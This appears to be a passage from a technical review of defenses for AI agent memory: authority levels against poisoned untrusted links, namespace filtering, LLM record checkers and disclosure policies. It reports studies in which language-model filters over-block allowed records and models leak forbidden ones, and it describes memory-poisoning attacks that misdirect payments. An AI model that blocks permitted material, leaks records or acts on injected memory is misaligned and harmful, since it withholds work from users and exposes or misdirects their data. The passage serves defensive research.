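One small test included both useful and malicious untrusted links. Removing all untrusted links stopped the attack but cut usefulness from 1.0 to 0. Fei and colleagues then tried a policy that sets a required level of authority for each type of action and lets untrusted links influence only the actions that require little. This policy also stopped the attack, and it kept usefulness at 1.0. The useful and malicious links looked the same in the graph, so no filter based on structure could have separated them.

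The test had only nine useful cases. All nine succeeded, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence. The policy also moves the loss of usefulness elsewhere, because a payment that depends on a useful but untrusted link would still lose that link.

In the revised paper's LoCoMo tests, ignoring all of the other speaker's links lost far more correct records than the own-records rule did. The number of correct records a restriction wrongly blocks therefore depends heavily on how finely it separates useful links from suspicious ones.

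### When the second search needs a second answer

The delay figure has the same limitation. AuthSelect's second search took between 0.038 and 0.052 seconds. The model call takes far longer, but the system didn't have to repeat it, because identical selections would lead to the same answer. If the selections differ, the model has to answer again. The average added delay is then

*D* = *s* + *d* × *m*,

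where *s* is the time for the second search, *d* is the share of requests for which the selections differ, and *m* is the time for a second model call. The clean tests fixed *d* at zero.

The reported percentages imply that a whole request took around two seconds. With *s* at 0.05 seconds and *m* at 1.9 seconds, the average added delay is 0.05 seconds when *d* is zero and 0.24 seconds, or 12%, when one request in ten produces different selections. At the 35.5% that Fei and colleagues measured for light attack links in another test, it would be 0.72 seconds, or 36%. A request whose selections differ takes nearly twice as long as before.

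*d* can also rise without an attack. In a store where colleagues, tools and customers all add useful links, removing the untrusted ones may often change the selection. The system could run both searches, then make both model calls at the same time, which would avoid most of the delay but still use two calls. If a person has to approve the request when there is a difference, the wait could be minutes or hours.

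Checks that need neither a second search nor a model are much faster. Thornton's permission check on each node, for example, took less than a millisecond.

### Searching only the right namespace

Restricting a search can also improve it. Wang and colleagues combined two public collections of long personal histories, RHELM and MemOps. The test portion had 3,767 questions and 182,908 memories belonging to 87 people or profiles. For each question, a plain vector search returned the top 20 records, either from all the histories or only from the namespace of the person concerned.

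| Records searched | Needed records found | Questions with at least 80% found | Comparisons per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All histories | 43.2% | 23.7% | 90,122 |
| The right namespace only | 53.3% | 31.1% | 1,551 |
| All histories, keeping the right namespace from the top 500 | 53.1% | 31.1% | 90,122 |
| Random records, about the same number | 6.1% | 2.4% | 1,540 |
| All needed records plus random others, same number | 84.0% | 74.7% | 1,551 |

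Searching one namespace found more of the evidence with 98.3% fewer similarity computations. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the time saved.

In this experiment, removing other people's records from the search could only move a needed record up the list, because every needed record was in the right namespace, every namespace label was correct, and a record's similarity score didn't depend on which other records were in the search. If a needed record ranks 24th and six of the records above it belong to other people, it moves up to 18th and enters the top 20. The experiment therefore shows only how large the gain was in these two collections.

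The first condition often fails in workplaces. The officer may need an office guideline stored outside her own namespace, which a search of her records alone would miss. The third condition fails for graph selectors, where removing records can change the scores of other records. Wang and colleagues say their result covers only flat stores.

The last two rows of the table help to explain the gain. Searching a random set of the same size found almost nothing, so the gain doesn't come from searching fewer records. When the set contained all the needed records and the rest were random, the search found 84.0% of the evidence, compared with 53.3% in the real namespace. Most of the remaining competition therefore came from the same person's other records, which tend to concern similar things and which a permission filter can't remove.

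The restriction also improved usefulness more than safety. It lowered the researchers' combined score, where lower is better, from 0.798 to 0.713. Of that improvement, 87% came from more questions reaching the 80% mark and the rest from cleaner lists. In the lists that reached the mark, the share of records from the wrong namespace fell from 8.4% to zero, but the share that broke some other policy rose from 9.4% to 10.1%.

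Three language models then answered 1,523 of the questions, once with each set of results. They were 5.3 to 6.8 percentage points more accurate with the restricted search's results, and declined to answer less often. This gain probably comes mostly from the additional evidence, though the comparison can't separate that from the effect of removing other people's records.

### Filtering a shared index

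The table also compares filtering before and after ranking. Fetching 500 candidates and then filtering them found almost as much evidence as searching the right namespace from the start, but it required as many comparisons as an unfiltered search.

Only about 1.7% of the searched records belonged to the right person, so 500 randomly chosen candidates would have included about nine of them. The filter did better than that because questions about somebody's life mostly match that person's own records. The margin would be smaller in an office where twenty people keep notes on the same project. Fetching 500 candidates guarantees a full list of 20 only if at most 96% of the candidates are hidden, according to the formula in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*.

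These figures come from exact search. A large service with an approximate index already skips most comparisons, so it would save less than 98.3%. Filtering can also cause such an index to miss records. Many of these indexes are searched by moving from one vector to similar ones nearby, and the search may stop before reaching the best permitted match if most of the neighbours are hidden. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

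A separate index for each role avoids the problem but takes more storage. Each vector in this study had 4,096 four-byte numbers, so the vectors for a million records take up about 16.4 gigabytes. If ten roles may all read the same million records, ten indexes need about 164 gigabytes, and a change to one record requires ten updates. The extra storage and updates are therefore smallest when roles share few records, as with unrelated customers, and largest when colleagues share nearly all of them.

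The speed of a shared index with early filtering depends on how much each user is allowed to read, as Büttcher and Clarke found with their file search.

### When the labels are wrong

Wang and colleagues added errors to the labels at rates of up to 50%. When the labels wrongly excluded 10% of the right person's records, the restricted search was still at least as good as searching everything. At 20%, it was worse. Missing labels and labels swapped between people gave the same result.

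Wrongly admitting records is harder to notice than wrongly blocking them. Even when the filter admitted half of the records it should have excluded, the restricted search still compared well with searching everything, but 16.7% of the material came from the wrong namespace. A developer who tests only whether the agent finds what it needs would miss this.

Labels for other rules left less room for error, but they were tested against a stricter standard, a restricted search whose labels were all correct. Wrongly marking 2% of records as forbidden by policy made the results worse, as did wrongly marking 2% as outdated. These were the lowest error rates tested.

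People may not agree on such labels. Two annotators with doctoral-level training independently judged 207 pairs, each made up of a record and a question. They disagreed once about whose record it was and 24 times about whether a policy prohibited its use. Because both considered most records allowed, they would often have agreed by chance, and their actual agreement about policy was barely better than that. Ownership is therefore a much more reliable basis for a filter than a written policy.

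### Why checking the text alone blocked needed records

If labels are missing, a language model could read each record and decide whether it is suitable. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 72 cases, giving the models only the text of the question and the records.

| Checker | Forbidden records caught | Needed records wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2% | 5.9% |
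| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.9% | 2.0% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol removed a record whose status was known, the record was forbidden only 35% of the time. To block no more than 1% of the needed records, GPT-5.6 Sol had to let every record through, and no setting of Gemini 3.6 Flash met that limit.

This is partly because the deciding fact often isn't in the text. For example, one question is about which seasonal ingredients Monica chose at the market. A stored note mentions "smoked trout and greens" and a morning at the market, but it belongs to Dr. Marcus Ellison. Its wording doesn't show whose note it is, but an ownership label would.

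A second test points to another cause. Wang and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios that changed whether one record was allowed and left the others as they were. The models detected the change but didn't apply it only to that record, and they blocked between 27% and 59% of the records that were allowed throughout.

Instead of filtering records, a system could rely on the model that writes the answer to leave out forbidden information. In the same scenarios, adding a relevant but forbidden record to the prompt didn't increase disclosure by GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it increased disclosure by DeepSeek V4 Pro by 15.6 percentage points. Sixteen scenarios are too few to establish that any of these models can be used safely without a filter.

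### Judging whether a memory suits the task

Some decisions require the system to judge whether a memory suits the task, and ownership labels can't help with that. For example, the officer may be allowed to read a claimant's medical history, and the history may be accurate, but it still doesn't belong in a letter to the plumber.

In HEAMS, Goel and colleagues added such a judgement to MilaMem, their experimental memory system. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each retrieved record with the current task. It passes on sensitive information only if the task clearly requires it and the recipient should have it, and withholds it in unclear cases.

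| Measure | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one leak | 57.6% | 31.8% |
| Inappropriate details revealed | 35.3% | 16.7% |
| Appropriate details included | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Helpful messages | 74.9% | 70.1% |
| Messages both helpful and free of leaks | 30.9% | 46.0% |

The policy nearly halved the number of tasks with a leak, but the agent also left out about one in eleven of the appropriate details it had included before. That seems a good tradeoff on average, but the results varied by subject. In healthcare tasks, the share of messages that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 34.3% to 55.9%. In education tasks, it fell from 42.3% to 39.7% because the messages became less helpful and many leaks remained.

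MilaMem was also already fairly cautious. Without a policy, HippoRAG 2 included 96.1% of the appropriate details and leaked in 71.7% of tasks. A policy might prevent more leaks in a system that supplies so much, but it could also block more useful material. Goel and colleagues tried the policy only on MilaMem, ran each configuration once, and didn't check the grading model against human judgements. Their token counts exclude the policy model, which may have to assess up to ten records per request.

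Such a model over-blocked in another of their tests, where it enforced rules about what the memory may store, such as a ban on health information. The researchers tested the same 96 facts under twelve rules, with each fact forbidden under one rule and allowed under the other eleven. The model blocked 81 of the 96 forbidden cases, but also 164 of the 1,056 allowed ones. Facts about government identity documents accounted for 62 of those 164 mistakes, health facts for 44, and facts about pets for none. The model apparently blocked information because it looked sensitive, even when the rule in force concerned something else.

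A similarity threshold is simpler and needs no second model. The system passes a memory to the model only if its similarity to the question exceeds a fixed value. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sets of cases. In the first, a memory from one part of the user's life should not affect an answer about another. In the second, the model should not agree with the user just because of a stored belief. In the third, the answer needs a stored memory.

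Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% cut failures from 50% to zero in the first set and from 88% to 14% in the second. But failures in the third set rose from 20% to 97%, leaving the agent with practically no useful memory. Similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, which is a poor guide to whether one is needed for the other. A note that a claimant is deaf has little in common with a request to arrange a phone call, but the agent shouldn't act on the request without the note.

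Using a language model as the filter gave a milder trade-off. Failures in the first set fell from 50% to 31%, but failures to use needed memories rose from 19% to 27%. Unwarranted agreement hardly changed, probably because a user's opinion about a subject looks relevant to any question about it.

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that would make models fail, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. They also counted failures differently across the sets, so a one-point fall in one set isn't equivalent to a one-point rise in another. In the first two sets, a case failed if any of three answers was bad. In the third, they judged one answer per case and counted partial use of the needed memories as a failure.

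A system can also learn from examples which memories to admit. MemGate (Wang et al., 2026) treats memory search as a boundary to defend and uses a trained gate to predict whether a memory suits the request. Such a gate would need the same paired measurements, because a strict gate can reduce leaks simply by admitting very few memories.

### A low-stakes answer and a payment

Suppose contractors' tools can add links to the claims office's graph memory. On Monday, the officer asks the agent which firm dried out a flat last year. On Tuesday, she tells it to pay that firm £8,000. Under Fei and colleagues' authority levels, the agent can use untrusted memory to answer Monday's question but needs authenticated memory to make Tuesday's payment.

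A rough calculation supports treating the two differently. Suppose a wrong answer on Monday costs £5 of the officer's time, and a missing record costs the same on either day because she has to look it up herself. In the revised ledger test, 22 of 499 attacked transfers (4.4%) went to the wrong recipient. On LoCoMo, ignoring all of the other speaker's links lost the correct record for about 11% of questions. These rates come from different tests, and a real office would have its own.

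Ignoring all untrusted links then costs 0.11 × £5, or £0.55 per request. Steering on Monday would cost an average of 0.044 × £5, or £0.22, even if somebody attacked every question. The restriction costs more than it could save, so the agent should answer from the whole graph and name its source.

On Tuesday, the expected loss from each attacked payment is 0.044 × £8,000, or about £350. The restriction saves more than it costs if attackers target more than about one payment in 640. The own-records rule would lower that threshold because it lost only about half a percentage point of the correct records on LoCoMo.

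The agent should therefore run both selections on Tuesday and pay only if the payees match. If they differ, or if the trusted records contain no payee, it should show the officer what it found and wait. The second model call adds about two seconds, which hardly matters for a payment. The £5 estimate for a missing record holds only if the agent stops and asks, since guessing a payee could cost the full £8,000.

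However, if the agent saves Monday's answer as its own note, the note has to keep the untrusted label. Otherwise, the agent may treat it as confirmation when it searches on Tuesday.
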